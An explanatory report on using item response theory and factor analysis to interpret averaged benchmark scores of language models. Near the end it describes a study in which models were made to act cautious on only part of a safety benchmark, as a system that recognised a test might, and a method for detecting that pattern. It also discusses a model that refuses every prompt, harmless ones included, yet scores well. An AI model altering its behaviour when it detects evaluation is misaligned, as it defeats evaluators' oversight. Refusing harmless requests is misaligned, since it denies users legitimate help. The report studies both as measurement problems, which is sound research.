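# Item response and factor models applied to averaged benchmark scores of language models

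## From single questions to latent ability: the basic ideas

Item response theory and factor analysis are families of statistical models from psychometrics, the science of building tests and interpreting their scores. Both use patterns in test scores to estimate a latent variable, a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as a pupil's ability in mathematics. Researchers now apply them to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are structured much like school exams, with a fixed set of questions and an agreed way of marking the answers.

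Factor analysis goes back to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well in classics also tended to do well in mathematics and at telling musical notes apart. He attributed this to one general ability. Item response theory took shape later, in work that included Georg Rasch's 1960 book on intelligence and attainment tests and Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968). Eight of the psychometricians in *Perspectives on Psychometrics Interviews with 20 Past Psychometric Society Presidents* named the 1968 book as the most significant work in the field.

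Researchers began applying these methods to language models in the 2020s, largely because they were dissatisfied with leaderboards, the public tables that rank language models by benchmark score. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) complain that benchmarks meant to measure similar abilities rank the same language model quite differently, and that many benchmarks barely separate the best systems. Truong and Koyejo (2025) add in *AI Measurement Science* that average accuracy is of little use for explaining why a language model succeeds or predicting where it will fail. They compare such a score to the height of the mercury in a thermometer, which can be read as a temperature only because physicists know how mercury expands with heat. Benchmark scores mostly lack any such theory.

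### What a plain average assumes

Here is a small leaderboard with invented scores. Each entry is the percentage of questions that a language model answered correctly.

| Language model | Reading | Science | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 70 | 50 | 72.0 |
| B | 90 | 66 | 63 | 73.0 |
| C | 84 | 60 | 36 | 60.0 |
| D | 78 | 52 | 31 | 53.7 |

B has the highest average by one point, although A beats B on two of the three benchmarks. B's lead comes from maths, where the scores vary almost twice as much as in reading or science. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12.5 points in maths, 6.7 in reading and 6.8 in science. The average weights the three benchmarks equally, but the maths scores affect the ranking more because they are more spread out.

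One remedy is to standardise the scores by subtracting each benchmark's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A then averages 0.97 and B 0.83, so the top two change places. But the standard deviation depends on which language models are in the table, so dropping D or adding ten weak systems would change every standardised score. Truong and Koyejo point out that the "population" of language models is arbitrary, since it consists of whatever researchers chose to test.

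The plain average also assumes that a point means the same on every benchmark. Going from 90 to 96 in reading removes six of every ten errors, while going from 50 to 56 in maths removes six of every fifty. Either gain adds two points to the average, and nothing in the table shows whether the two deserve equal credit. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, traces the problem to individual questions, which simple averaging treats as interchangeable and equally hard even though they almost never are.

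### Items and the response curve

Psychometricians call a single question an item. Marking every language model on every item produces a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each language model and a column for each item. Truong and Koyejo use a grid from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard with 4,416 rows and 21,176 columns. A ranking by accuracy uses only the row averages, so it omits the information in the columns, such as which items nearly every language model gets right and which ones only the strong language models get right.

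Item response theory (IRT) puts that information to use by fitting a curve to each item. A common choice is the two-parameter logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a language model answers the item correctly. θ (theta) is the model's ability, on a scale that by convention has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the test-takers. The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of success is one half. The slope a, also called discrimination, determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

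Suppose an item has difficulty b = 1 and slope a = 1.5. For a language model of average ability, θ = 0, the exponent is −1.5 × (0 − 1) = 1.5. Since exp(1.5) is about 4.48, the probability of a correct answer is P = 1/(1 + 4.48), or 0.18. The probability is 0.50 at θ = 1 and 0.82 at θ = 2. If the slope is 0.5 and the difficulty is unchanged, the probabilities at the same three abilities are 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62. Moving from θ = 0 to θ = 2 raises the probability of success by 64 percentage points on the steep item and by 24 on the flat one, so a correct answer on the steep item is much better evidence of high ability.

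A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same slope. A richer version adds a floor for guessing. On a multiple-choice item with four options, a floor of 0.25 raises the earlier probability of 0.18 to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.18, or about 0.39.

A person may answer the same question differently on different days, but, as Truong and Koyejo note, a language model often gives the same answer every time when its user switches off random sampling. For such a system, it makes more sense to read the probability P as the share of items that a language model of that ability would get right, among many items with the same slope and difficulty.

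The choice of curve determines whether counting correct answers is enough to estimate ability. In Rasch's version, the number of correct answers holds all the information about ability, so knowing which items were answered correctly adds nothing. Truong and Koyejo prove this and conclude that an accuracy score discards information when slopes differ. Suppose one language model gets only the steep item right and another gets only the flat item right. Both have one correct answer out of two, but the two-parameter version weights each correct answer by its item's slope. The weighted totals are therefore 1.5 and 0.5, and the first language model receives the higher ability estimate.

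Under the two-parameter curve, if every language model has answered the same items, the slopes alone set the weights. Difficulty matters when language models have answered different items, because one may have faced an easier set. Federiakin describes the correction a little differently, saying that correct answers to harder items should count for more, which is not quite how the two-parameter curve works.

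### One factor behind several benchmarks

Most leaderboards publish no grid of single answers. They publish benchmark averages, which psychometricians would call parcels, and an average can fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Factor analysis suits scores that vary continuously. With a single latent variable, here called a factor, it describes each score like this:

x = mean + loading × factor + residual

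The mean is the benchmark's average score over all language models. The factor is one number per language model, the same on every benchmark, again with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loading is how many points the expected score rises when the factor rises by one unit. The residual is the rest of the score.

Four language models are far too few to fit a factor model, so imagine that several hundred had been tested on the three benchmarks, with the same means and spreads as in the table. Suppose the loading for maths is 10 points and language model B has a factor score of 0.8. The mean in maths is 45, so the equation predicts a score of 45 + 10 × 0.8 = 53. B scored 63, which leaves a residual of 10 points. In this made-up example, B is better at maths than its factor score would predict.

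The loading takes a handier form if one first standardises the scores. Dividing 10 points by the standard deviation of 12.5 gives 0.80, and with a single factor this standardised loading is also the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together.)

The item curve and the factor equation are closely related. Multiplying out a(θ − b) gives aθ − ab, which is a slope times a latent variable plus a constant, so the slope a plays the same role as a loading. Truong and Koyejo show that the Rasch model is a one-factor model for right-or-wrong answers in which all loadings are equal.

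The factor equation earns its keep by explaining correlations. Let the standardised loadings be 0.95 for science, 0.80 for maths and 0.60 for reading, and assume that the residuals have no relation to the factor or to one another. Two benchmarks can then move together only through the factor, and the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

- science and maths: 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76
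- science and reading: 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57
- maths and reading: 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

An analyst has to work in the other direction, from correlations to loadings. With three benchmarks, science's squared loading is the product of the two correlations that involve science, divided by the third: 0.76 × 0.57 / 0.48 = 0.9025, which gives a loading of 0.95. But estimating three loadings uses all three correlations, leaving none to test whether a single factor fits. A fourth benchmark gives six correlations for four loadings, so the data can then contradict the single-factor model.

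### Common variance, unique variance and local independence

Squaring a standardised loading gives the share of a benchmark's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that the factor accounts for. This share is called the common variance, and the rest is the unique variance.

| Benchmark | Loading | Common variance | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.95 | 90% | 10% |
| Maths | 0.80 | 64% | 36% |
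| Reading | 0.60 | 36% | 64% |

The last column may contain more than noise. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, split unique variance into random measurement error and specific variance, which is systematic but belongs to one test alone. An ordinary factor analysis estimates only their total, as *Factor Analysis Procedures Revisited from the Comprehensive Model* confirms with simulated data. So the 64 per cent for reading might reflect sloppy marking, or a real skill with long passages that neither of the other benchmarks requires.

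For language models, the second explanation will often be more likely. Federiakin observes that measurement error becomes negligible on a sufficiently long test, and benchmarks are long. If the maths benchmark has 1,000 items, luck in which items suit a model shifts its score by a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. The standard deviation of scores across models is 12.5 points, so this luck accounts for under 2 per cent of the variance. Nearly all of the 36 per cent that is unique to maths would then have to come from something else, and skill at that kind of maths problem is an obvious candidate.

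All these calculations assume that the residuals are unrelated. This is a case of local independence, the assumption that scores are unrelated once the latent variables are held fixed. IRT rests on the same assumption. If language models of a given ability have a 0.8 chance of answering one item correctly and a 0.5 chance on another, 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of them should get both right. If both items depend on the same tricky paragraph, the figure will be higher, because a model that interprets the paragraph correctly is more likely to get each item right.

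Benchmarks can break the assumption too. Suppose maths and reading scores correlate at 0.60, but the loadings imply a correlation of 0.48. The extra 0.12 is a residual covariance, an association that the factor doesn't explain. According to Federiakin, an analyst can add it to the statistical model as a link between the two benchmarks, or add a second factor. Either way, the analyst has to look at what the benchmarks contain before interpreting the result.

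Even a perfect fit would not explain why the scores correlate. Truong and Koyejo mostly treat a latent variable as a common cause of the scores, but they also describe an alternative, the network view, in which skills strengthen one another directly and there is no single underlying ability. They concede that data often cannot distinguish the two.

### Factor analysis and principal component analysis

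Many software packages offer principal component analysis (PCA) as the default way to reduce several scores to one or two, and people often use its name interchangeably with factor analysis. PCA computes the weighted sum of scores that retains the most total variance, whereas factor analysis estimates latent variables that explain the correlations between scores. Factor analysis also estimates the variance unique to each score separately, while PCA mixes it into the components.

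PCA on the three invented benchmarks, whose correlations are 0.76, 0.57 and 0.48, gives a first component that accounts for 74 per cent of the total variance, whereas the common variance in the table above averages 63 per cent. The loadings on the component are 0.915 for science, 0.880 for maths and 0.777 for reading. Reading has the most unique variance, and its loading rises the most, from 0.60 in the factor model. Someone who saw only the PCA output would think that reading is a much better indicator of the shared ability than it is.

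Real data show the same kind of gap. Costello and Osborne (2005), in *Best Practices in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, ran both methods on 13 questionnaire items that 24,599 American students had answered about their parents, their language skills and their maths. The components accounted for 69.6 per cent of the variance on average and the factors for 59.8 per cent. Some loadings fell from 0.72 under PCA to about 0.60 under factor analysis, while the highest ones hardly changed. Costello and Osborne prefer factor analysis but report that statisticians disagree, some holding that the two methods give almost the same answer and others that PCA is better. The two methods do give similar answers when every loading is high, because there is then little unique variance to mix in.

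A large share of explained variance is a poor sign of success. Preacher and MacCallum revisit a 1967 example in which a fictional analyst, Tom Swift, measures 63 metal boxes in 11 ways. Five basic properties, including density and cost per pound, determine all 11 measurements. Swift's PCA keeps three components, which account for 90.7 per cent of the variance, but it lumps density together with cost per pound although the two are unrelated. Preacher and MacCallum blame several of Swift's choices, starting with his use of PCA and including his rule for how many components to keep.

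### Does an average need equal loadings?

Psychometricians still disagree about how much a plain average assumes. Daniel McNeish and Melissa Wolf argue that adding up scores with equal weights implicitly assumes a one-factor model with equal loadings and equal error variances, and that anyone who does so should test that model. On their view, the leaderboard average is hard to justify when the loadings are unequal, such as 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60.

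*Thinking thrice about sum scores* calls this claim "fundamentally flawed" because equal loadings would justify a sum, but it does not follow that a sum requires them. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* agrees, arguing that a broad class of IRT models with one dominant latent variable supports using the sum score under much weaker conditions.

The critics' logic is correct, and it partly supports the leaderboard's use of averages. If one factor with positive loadings underlies the benchmarks and the scores are roughly normally distributed, a language model with a higher average will tend to score higher on the factor, whatever the exact loadings. Unequal loadings make the average a less precise measure of the factor. In the running example, the equally weighted average of the three standardised scores correlates with the factor at 0.91. Science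 alone correlates at 0.95, so averaging in the other two benchmarks makes the estimate worse. Factor scores, which give more weight to benchmarks with little unique variance, correlate at 0.96.

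## Benchmark averages as parcels

Before fitting a factor model, psychologists often average a few questionnaire items into a single score, called a parcel. A nine-item scale, for example, might become three parcels of three items each. Parceling has a long history. Sterba and MacCallum (2010), in *Variability in Parameter Estimates and Model Fit Across Repeated Allocations of Items*, cite a review of psychology journals in which a fifth of the studies using structural equation models (factor models that also relate the factors to one another) had parceled their items.

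Someone analysing a leaderboard seldom gets to choose the parcels, because the leaderboard publishes one average per benchmark. Some of these parcels contain more than 10,000 items. Federiakin, whose factor analysis of the Hugging Face leaderboard starts from such averages, attributes the size of benchmarks to their developers' apparent assumption that they must sample every aspect of a skill. Psychologists more often define the skill first and then write a much smaller set of items that depend on it.

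### Why analysts work with averages

Many benchmarks publish no item-level results, so only their averages can be modelled. Where item-level results are available, there are usually too many items for the number of language models, whereas human exams tend to have far more test-takers than questions. The two-parameter curve needs a difficulty and a slope for every item. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 13,232 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers subjects from law to physics, so its curves have 26,464 item parameters. It includes 4,272 language models, an unusually large number, but about 98 per cent are community-made variants of a fairly small set of base systems.

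An ordinary factor analysis of those items would start from about 87.5 million correlations, one for each pair. Averaging the items within each of MMLU's 56 subjects reduces this to 1,540 correlations.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) show in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that item slopes can be greatly overestimated when there are few test-takers. They randomly divided up to 192 language models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the steepest slopes in one half, and estimated the slopes of the same items again in the other. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the items kept only 28 per cent of their original slope. With few test-takers, an item can by luck separate the stronger language models from the weaker ones perfectly. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step, and the slope estimate grows without limit. Penalising extreme values raised the proportion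 of the original slope that the items kept to 68 per cent.

Xie and colleagues also warn that a single ability fitted to all the items pooled together may mostly reflect the longest subjects. MMLU, for example, has 1,534 items on professional law and 91 on college physics. They instead estimate a separate ability for each subject and define general ability as the set of scores closest, on average, to those for all 56 subjects. This gives every subject equal weight regardless of how many items it has, just as a leaderboard that averages its benchmarks gives each benchmark equal weight.

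### What averaging removes and what it keeps

*Parceling in Structural Equation Modeling*, by Little, Rioux and colleagues, gives the standard argument for parcels. It splits an item's score into a part shared with the other items and a part unique to that item. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged. The unique parts are unrelated from one item to the next, so they partly cancel, and in an average of k items the unique variance falls to 1/k of what it was in a single item. If 40 per cent of each item's variance is shared, the shared proportion in a parcel of two items is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60/2), or 57 per cent. Averages also follow a bell curve more closely than single items do, which Matsunaga illustrated with graphs in 2008.

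For a long benchmark the gain is very large, but T needs careful interpretation. Suppose that 3 per cent of the variance of a typical item comes from general ability, 1 per cent from a skill that all of this benchmark's items require but other benchmarks do not, and 96 per cent from features of the individual item and chance. In the average of 1,000 such items, general ability accounts for 73 per cent of the variance, the benchmark-specific skill for 24 per cent and everything else for 2 per cent. Averaging removes almost all the noise, but the ratio of general to benchmark-specific variance stays at three to one, and adding more questions of the same kind would not change it.

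Even defenders of parceling attach conditions to it. Little, Cunningham, Shahar and Widaman (2002) strongly recommended that researchers find out what their items measure, and how many dimensions they have, before combining them. Sterba and MacCallum describe parceling as safest when there is a single group of test-takers, the items are known to measure one latent variable, and the researcher wants to relate latent variables to one another rather than develop a test. *Why the items versus parcels controversy needn't be one* (2013), which Little also co-wrote, treats parcels as a tool and concludes that "no absolute pro or con stance is warranted". Leaderboards fall short of the safest case because their language models come from many developers and few people have checked how many dimensions the items have.

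### The objections to parcels

The most serious objection is that an average can hide differences in what its items measure. If a maths benchmark is half algebra and half geometry, a language model that gets 80 per cent of the algebra and 40 per cent of the geometry right has the same average as one with the reverse scores. A factor model fitted to the averages cannot distinguish the two language models.

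Bandalos found in 2002 that averaging items into parcels improves measures of a statistical model's fit, but some of that improvement can come from averaging away evidence against the model. A study of marathon runners, *Flow as the mediating mechanism in marathon events*, reports fit with individual items and with parcels. The CFI, a common index where 1 is perfect and analysts usually want at least 0.95, rose from 0.907 with items to 0.972 with parcels. The RMSEA, another common index where 0 is perfect and analysts usually want less than about 0.06, worsened slightly, from 0.035 to 0.042. The paper nonetheless describes the parcel version as the better fit.

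In *Why item parcels are (almost) never appropriate* (2013), Marsh, Lüdtke and colleagues propose a way to check whether parcels are defensible. The analyst fits two statistical models to the items, a strict one in which each item loads on a single factor and a looser one in which items may load on several. Parcels are defensible if both models fit acceptably and equally well and lead to similar interpretations, but usually not if the looser model fits better.

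Sterba and MacCallum ask how much the results depend on which items go into which parcel, a separate problem that arises even when the items all measure one thing. Twelve items can be assigned to three labelled parcels of four in 34,650 ways. With an infinite sample, the results do not depend on the assignment, provided that the items for each factor measure nothing else. A parcel's unstandardised loading is then the average of its items' loadings, and the correlations between factors stay the same. With real samples, different assignments put chance correlations between items into different parcels, so the results can differ.

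Their simulations covered 72 conditions, with 100 samples and 100 random deals in each. The true correlation between the two factors was always 0.25. In one sample of 75 test-takers, with item loadings of 0.40, the estimated correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.43 depending on the deal. With loadings of 0.70 and 250 test-takers, the range was close to zero. They then dealt the items of a real personality and social-support survey of 102 students into parcels 100 times. The CFI ran from 0.843 to 1.000 and the RMSEA from 0.000 to 0.090, so fit to the same data could look poor or perfect depending on the deal. They recommend averaging the results over many deals.

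In some data sets, the results depend less on how items are assigned to parcels. In *Meaning in life and psychological wellbeing as predictors of academic self-efficacy*, a study of Peruvian students, the coefficient for the strongest predictor was 0.58 to 0.59 across three alternative random assignments and 0.62 in the item-level analysis. Choi and colleagues, however, compared eight ways of forming parcels and found large differences among them and an overall advantage for the item-level analysis.

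### When the benchmark's authors chose the groups

Some of this criticism applies less to leaderboards. An analyst who uses the published averages cannot try a hundred ways of assigning items to parcels and keep the one that fits best. Chance also matters less, because its effect shrinks as the number of items per parcel grows.

But benchmark authors group their items by subject, format or whatever they set out to test, rather than at random. Regrouping the same items by, say, the number of reasoning steps required could change the correlations between the averages, even with an unlimited supply of language models. Sterba and MacCallum's guarantee for infinite samples doesn't cover this, since it assumes that the items measure nothing beyond their intended factor.

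But grouping items by content can limit the effect of an unwanted influence they share. Hall, Snell and Foust (1999) simulated items with such an influence and found that estimates were more accurate when those items were in the same parcel. If one benchmark has an odd answer format, averaging within the benchmark keeps the format's effect in that benchmark's unique variance, where it does little to distort the common factor. This doesn't work if several benchmarks share a format, as many do with multiple choice.

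The objection about hidden dimensions applies fully to benchmark averages, because items that someone else grouped may still measure different abilities. The check that Marsh and colleagues propose requires answers to individual items, which are not published for many benchmarks. The analyst still decides which benchmarks to include and whether to enter each as one score or several.

### The slope of a parcel reflects the spread of difficulty

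Averaging also changes the meaning of the slope, because the gradient of an average score depends on the spread of item difficulties as well as on the item slopes. Suppose every item in a benchmark has slope 1, half the items have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty +2. A language model of ability 0 answers 88 per cent of the easy items and 12 per cent of the hard ones correctly, for an average of 50 per cent. The gradient of a response curve with slope 1 is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. This is about 0.105 for both kinds of item, so the gradient of the average is also about 0.105. If all the items had difficulty 0, the average would still be 50 per cent, but the gradient would be 0.25.

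| Ability | Average score, difficulties −2 and +2 | Average score, all difficulties 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 61% | 73% |
| 2 | 74% | 88% |
| 3 | 86% | 95% |
| 4 | 94% | 98% |

A logistic curve with slope a has a gradient of a/4 at its midpoint. An analyst who saw only the averages near ability 0 would conclude that the spread-out benchmark has a slope of 4 × 0.105 = 0.42. A benchmark of poor items, all with difficulty 0 and slope 0.42, would look the same there. The estimated slope therefore depends on both the quality of the items and the spread of their difficulties.

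Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fit a curve of this kind to whole benchmarks, and their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They interpret the slope as a parameter that "controls the spread in difficulty of the tasks". This interpretation is correct if the items on every benchmark separate stronger from weaker models equally well. Someone trained in item response theory would be more likely to attribute a low slope to items that separate models poorly, and benchmark averages near the midpoint cannot distinguish the two readings.

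A low slope is no reason to discard a benchmark, either. Between abilities 3 and 4, the score on the spread-out benchmark in the table rises by 8 points, while the score on the other rises by 3 and is nearly at its ceiling. With 1,000 items, the standard error of an ability estimate at 3 is about 0.10 on the spread-out benchmark and 0.15 on the other. At ability 0, it is about 0.10 on the spread-out benchmark and 0.06 on the other.

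### Splitting a benchmark in two

The number of parcels matters as well as their content. If the maths benchmark in the previous section's small leaderboard had been published as two benchmarks, each giving every language model the same score as the whole, maths would supply two of the four scores, and its weight in the average would rise from a third to a half. In raw scores, B's lead over A would grow from 1 point to 4. In standardised scores, A led by 0.97 to 0.83, but after the split B would lead by 0.98 to 0.83, even though every model's answers would be the same.

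Factor analysis does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose that the two maths halves correlate at 0.97 and that each keeps the old correlations of 0.76 with science and 0.48 with reading. Fitting one factor by least squares to the four scores gives the following loadings:

| Benchmark | Loading before the split | Loading after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Maths (each half) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
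| Reading | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The factor has moved towards maths because skill that was unique to one benchmark is now common to two, and the statistical model treats them as separate benchmarks. An analyst who knows that they are halves of one benchmark can add a residual covariance of 0.33 between them, which restores the old loadings exactly.

Ho and colleagues' method has the same sensitivity because it fits curves by least squares, with each benchmark score as a separate observation. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves therefore gives it about twice the weight in the capability estimates.

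Benchmarks developed separately can still be near-duplicates. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test whether language models refuse harmful requests, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that abilities estimated from the two correlate at 0.89. A safety average that includes both therefore counts much the same behaviour twice.

### What the single answers show

Four item-level studies, each covering several benchmarks, give an idea of what the averages leave out. Two of them, by Zhou and colleagues and by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, appeared earlier in this report. The other two are *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) and *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2. The four studies differ greatly in how many items they have for each language model.

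| Study | Language models | Benchmarks | Items | Items per language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kipnis and colleagues | 5,055 with all six benchmarks | 6 | 28,632 | 6 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 | 8 | 5,255 | 27 |
| Ai2 | 100 | 16 | over 34,000 | over 340 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 | 11 | 41,871 | 3,489 |

Kipnis and colleagues had the most language models but still cut each benchmark to 350 items before fitting response curves, partly to raise the ratio of language models to items. For each benchmark, they drew 10,000 random subsets of that size and kept the one that best predicted the full score. They then fitted the curves and selected the most informative items at each level of ability, which left 858 items, or 3 per cent of the original pool. These items predicted a language model's average over all six full benchmarks with a typical error of 0.58 points, compared with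 0.80 points for the best of 10,000 random selections of the same size.

Most of the 28,632 questions were therefore redundant for ranking the models, which a published average does not show. But the result also supports the use of averages. When Kipnis and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the six estimated abilities, one factor accounted for 79.3 per cent of the variance and correlated at 0.94 with the plain average. They caution that many of the language models are fine-tuned versions of one another, and that in the extreme case the analysis would resemble testing "several batches of clones".

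Zhou and colleagues estimated how hard the items are with PSN-IRT, a method in which one neural network estimates each language model's ability and another estimates four properties of each item: slope, difficulty, a floor for guessing and a ceiling. The ceiling is the share of correct answers that even a very able system would reach, and a wrong answer key, for instance, could push it below 100 per cent. On their scale, item difficulties rarely exceed 1.0, while the best language models have abilities above 3.0. At slope 1, with no floor or ceiling, a language model of ability 3 has an 88 per cent chance of answering an item of difficulty 1 correctly. An average of 88 per cent could equally come from a benchmark on which a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, which would need corrected answers rather than harder questions.

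The estimates for individual items may be unreliable, because each item's four parameters are fitted to only 12 right-or-wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues tested stability by refitting on random subsets of the items, and the new parameters correlated with the old ones at between 0.74 and 0.95. However, every refit used the same 12 language models, so the test does not show how much the estimates would change with a different set of models.

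Ai2's BenchMIRT study addresses hidden dimensions most directly. Its model gives each language model two abilities and each item a slope on both. Ai2 did not specify what each benchmark was supposed to measure, and the two dimensions that emerged correspond to general reasoning and safety. Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but some did not. BBQ, a test of social bias that developers usually count as a safety benchmark, correlates at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and at −0.06 with the safety dimension. WMDP, which tests for dangerous knowledge and gives higher scores to language models that lack it, correlates at −0.89 with reasoning, so a language model can score well on it because it is weak.

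Other benchmarks combine items that measure different things. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts, which a language model should refuse, and 250 harmless ones, which it should answer. Ai2 found that the harmful prompts are associated with safety and the harmless ones with reasoning. A useless system that refuses everything scores 2,000 out of 2,250, or 89 per cent. A useful system that answers every harmless prompt but refuses only 87.5 per cent of the harmful ones gets the same average.

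HarmBench is also mixed, because its questions about copyrighted text have much less to do with safety than the rest. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) supports this with separate data. It compares the correlations among HarmBench items with those in random data of the same shape, and finds more than one dimension. It remains unclear what the extra dimensions represent.

In the safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, some benchmarks conflict with each other. The researchers estimated each language model's ability on each of eight benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance and fitted the data poorly (RMSEA 0.32). Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 per cent. OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises models for refusing harmless requests, correlates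 negatively with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (between −0.67 and −0.77).

If two standardised safety scores correlate at −0.7, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.39, so a combined score cancels out most of the difference between strict and permissive systems. For HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which correlate at 0.89, the standard deviation is 0.97. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* accordingly cautions in its summary that a single safety average can count one behaviour several times or cancel it. Correlations between the benchmark averages would have been enough to show that some benchmarks oppose each other, a pattern hidden only by averaging across benchmarks.

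Another of their results required the answers to individual items. They instructed language models to be as cautious as possible on only part of HarmBench, as a system might if it recognised a test. Such a system can get an ordinary total while failing easy items and passing hard ones. They compared each pattern of answers with the one expected at that ability, which caught at least 80 per cent of these cases but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of normal systems.

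How much useful information averaging loses depends on what the analyst wants to predict. When Ai2 predicted whether a language model would answer an unseen question correctly, BenchMIRT was right 79 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for a method that used only the model's benchmark average. The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking language models by their performance on randomly chosen unseen questions.

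## Statistical models for scores between 0 and 1

Neither of the standard statistical models suits a benchmark average. The two-parameter curve gives the probability of a right answer, so it applies to answers marked right or wrong, not to an average such as 73 per cent. Ordinary factor analysis can take averages, but it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, whereas a benchmark average must lie between 0 and 1.

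The factor model can predict impossible scores, as it does for the reading benchmark in the small leaderboard. This benchmark has a mean of 87, a standard deviation of 6.7 and a standardised loading of 0.60, so the expected score rises by 4 points for each unit of the factor. A language model with a factor score of 2 has an expected score of 95. The residual has a standard deviation of 5.4 points at every factor score, which implies that about 18 per cent of language models with a factor score of 2 score above 100. At a factor score of 3.5, even the expected score is above 100, at 101.

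Analysts account for the limits at 0 and 1 by transforming the scores, fitting an S-shaped curve to the untransformed scores, or replacing the normal distribution with one confined to values from 0 to 1.

### The continuous response model

The oldest solution comes from the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima. Her graded response model handles items marked in steps, such as 0 to 5 points, with a separate curve for the chance of reaching each step. Samejima (1973) extended the model to continuous scores in *Homogeneous Case of the Continuous Response Model*. Each score x then has its own difficulty, which is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of scoring x or better.

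The analyst still has to specify how that difficulty rises with the score. Wang and Zeng (1998), in *Item Parameter Estimation for a Continuous Response Model Using an EM Algorithm*, developed an estimation procedure that performed well on simulated data. RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R, gives their version of the formula. For scores between 0 and 1 it is:

P(score ≥ x) = Φ(a(θ − b − logit(x)/α))

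Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve. The logit of x is log(x/(1 − x)), which rises from minus infinity at 0 to plus infinity at 1. The parameter α links the score scale to the ability scale. At x = 0.5 the logit is zero, so the difficulty b is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of scoring at least 50 per cent. The slope a again measures discrimination.

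A little algebra turns this into factor analysis. Write l for logit(x). Scoring at least x is the same event as having a logit of at least l, and the expression inside Φ can be rearranged:

a(θ − b − l/α) = (α(θ − b) − l) / (α/a)

A normal variable with mean m and standard deviation s exceeds l with probability Φ((m − l)/s). At a given ability, therefore, the logit of the score is normal with mean α(θ − b) and standard deviation α/a. In other words:

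logit(score) = easiness + loading × ability + residual

The easiness is −αb and the loading is α, so this is the factor equation with the logit of the score in place of the score.

Drawing on Ferrando (2002), Federiakin describes factor analysis of logits as an approximation to the continuous response model. He traces this approximation to Bejar's *An application of the continuous response level model to personality measurement* (1977). Bejar applied Samejima's approach to questionnaire scales for impulsivity and harm avoidance and found that it fitted men's responses better than women's.

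For a complete table with no scores of exactly 0 or 1, the loadings and easiness values that make the logits most likely also make the scores most likely. This is because the probability density of a score x equals the density of its logit multiplied by 1/(x(1 − x)), which does not depend on the parameters. The model is still approximate in assuming that the logits of real benchmark averages are normal, with the same spread at every ability. Federiakin points out that, with this approach, the analyst can use all the tools of factor analysis, for example to test whether a second factor is needed.

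Suppose a benchmark has an easiness of 0.5, a loading of 1.2 and a residual standard deviation of 0.4, all in logits.

| Ability | Expected logit | Score at that logit | Scores within one residual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 62% | 52–71% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 85% | 79–89% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 95% | 92–96% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 98% | 98–99% |

No score can pass 100 per cent, and the scatter narrows as scores approach it. (The third column is the median score. The mean is slightly closer to 50 per cent.)

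### What logits do near the floor and the ceiling

The logit transform keeps scores within bounds, but it also magnifies small differences near 0 and 1. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a language model with one correct answer scores 0.5 per cent, and a model with four scores 2 per cent. On the logit scale, this three-question difference is larger than the 50-question difference between scores of 50 and 75 per cent.

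| Scores compared | Gap in points | Gap in logits | After clipping to 0.1–99.9% | After clipping to 1–99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 25 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5% and 2% | 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 98% and 99.5% | 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 0% and 0.5% | 0.5 | infinite | 1.61 | 0 |

Clipping means replacing every score outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. Logits require clipping or a similar adjustment if any language model scores exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Clipping at 0.1 per cent leaves the logit gap between scores of 0.5 and 2 per cent unchanged, and the gap between no correct answers and one correct answer is even larger. Clipping at 1 per cent halves the first gap and removes the second, but it treats language models that may really differ as equal.

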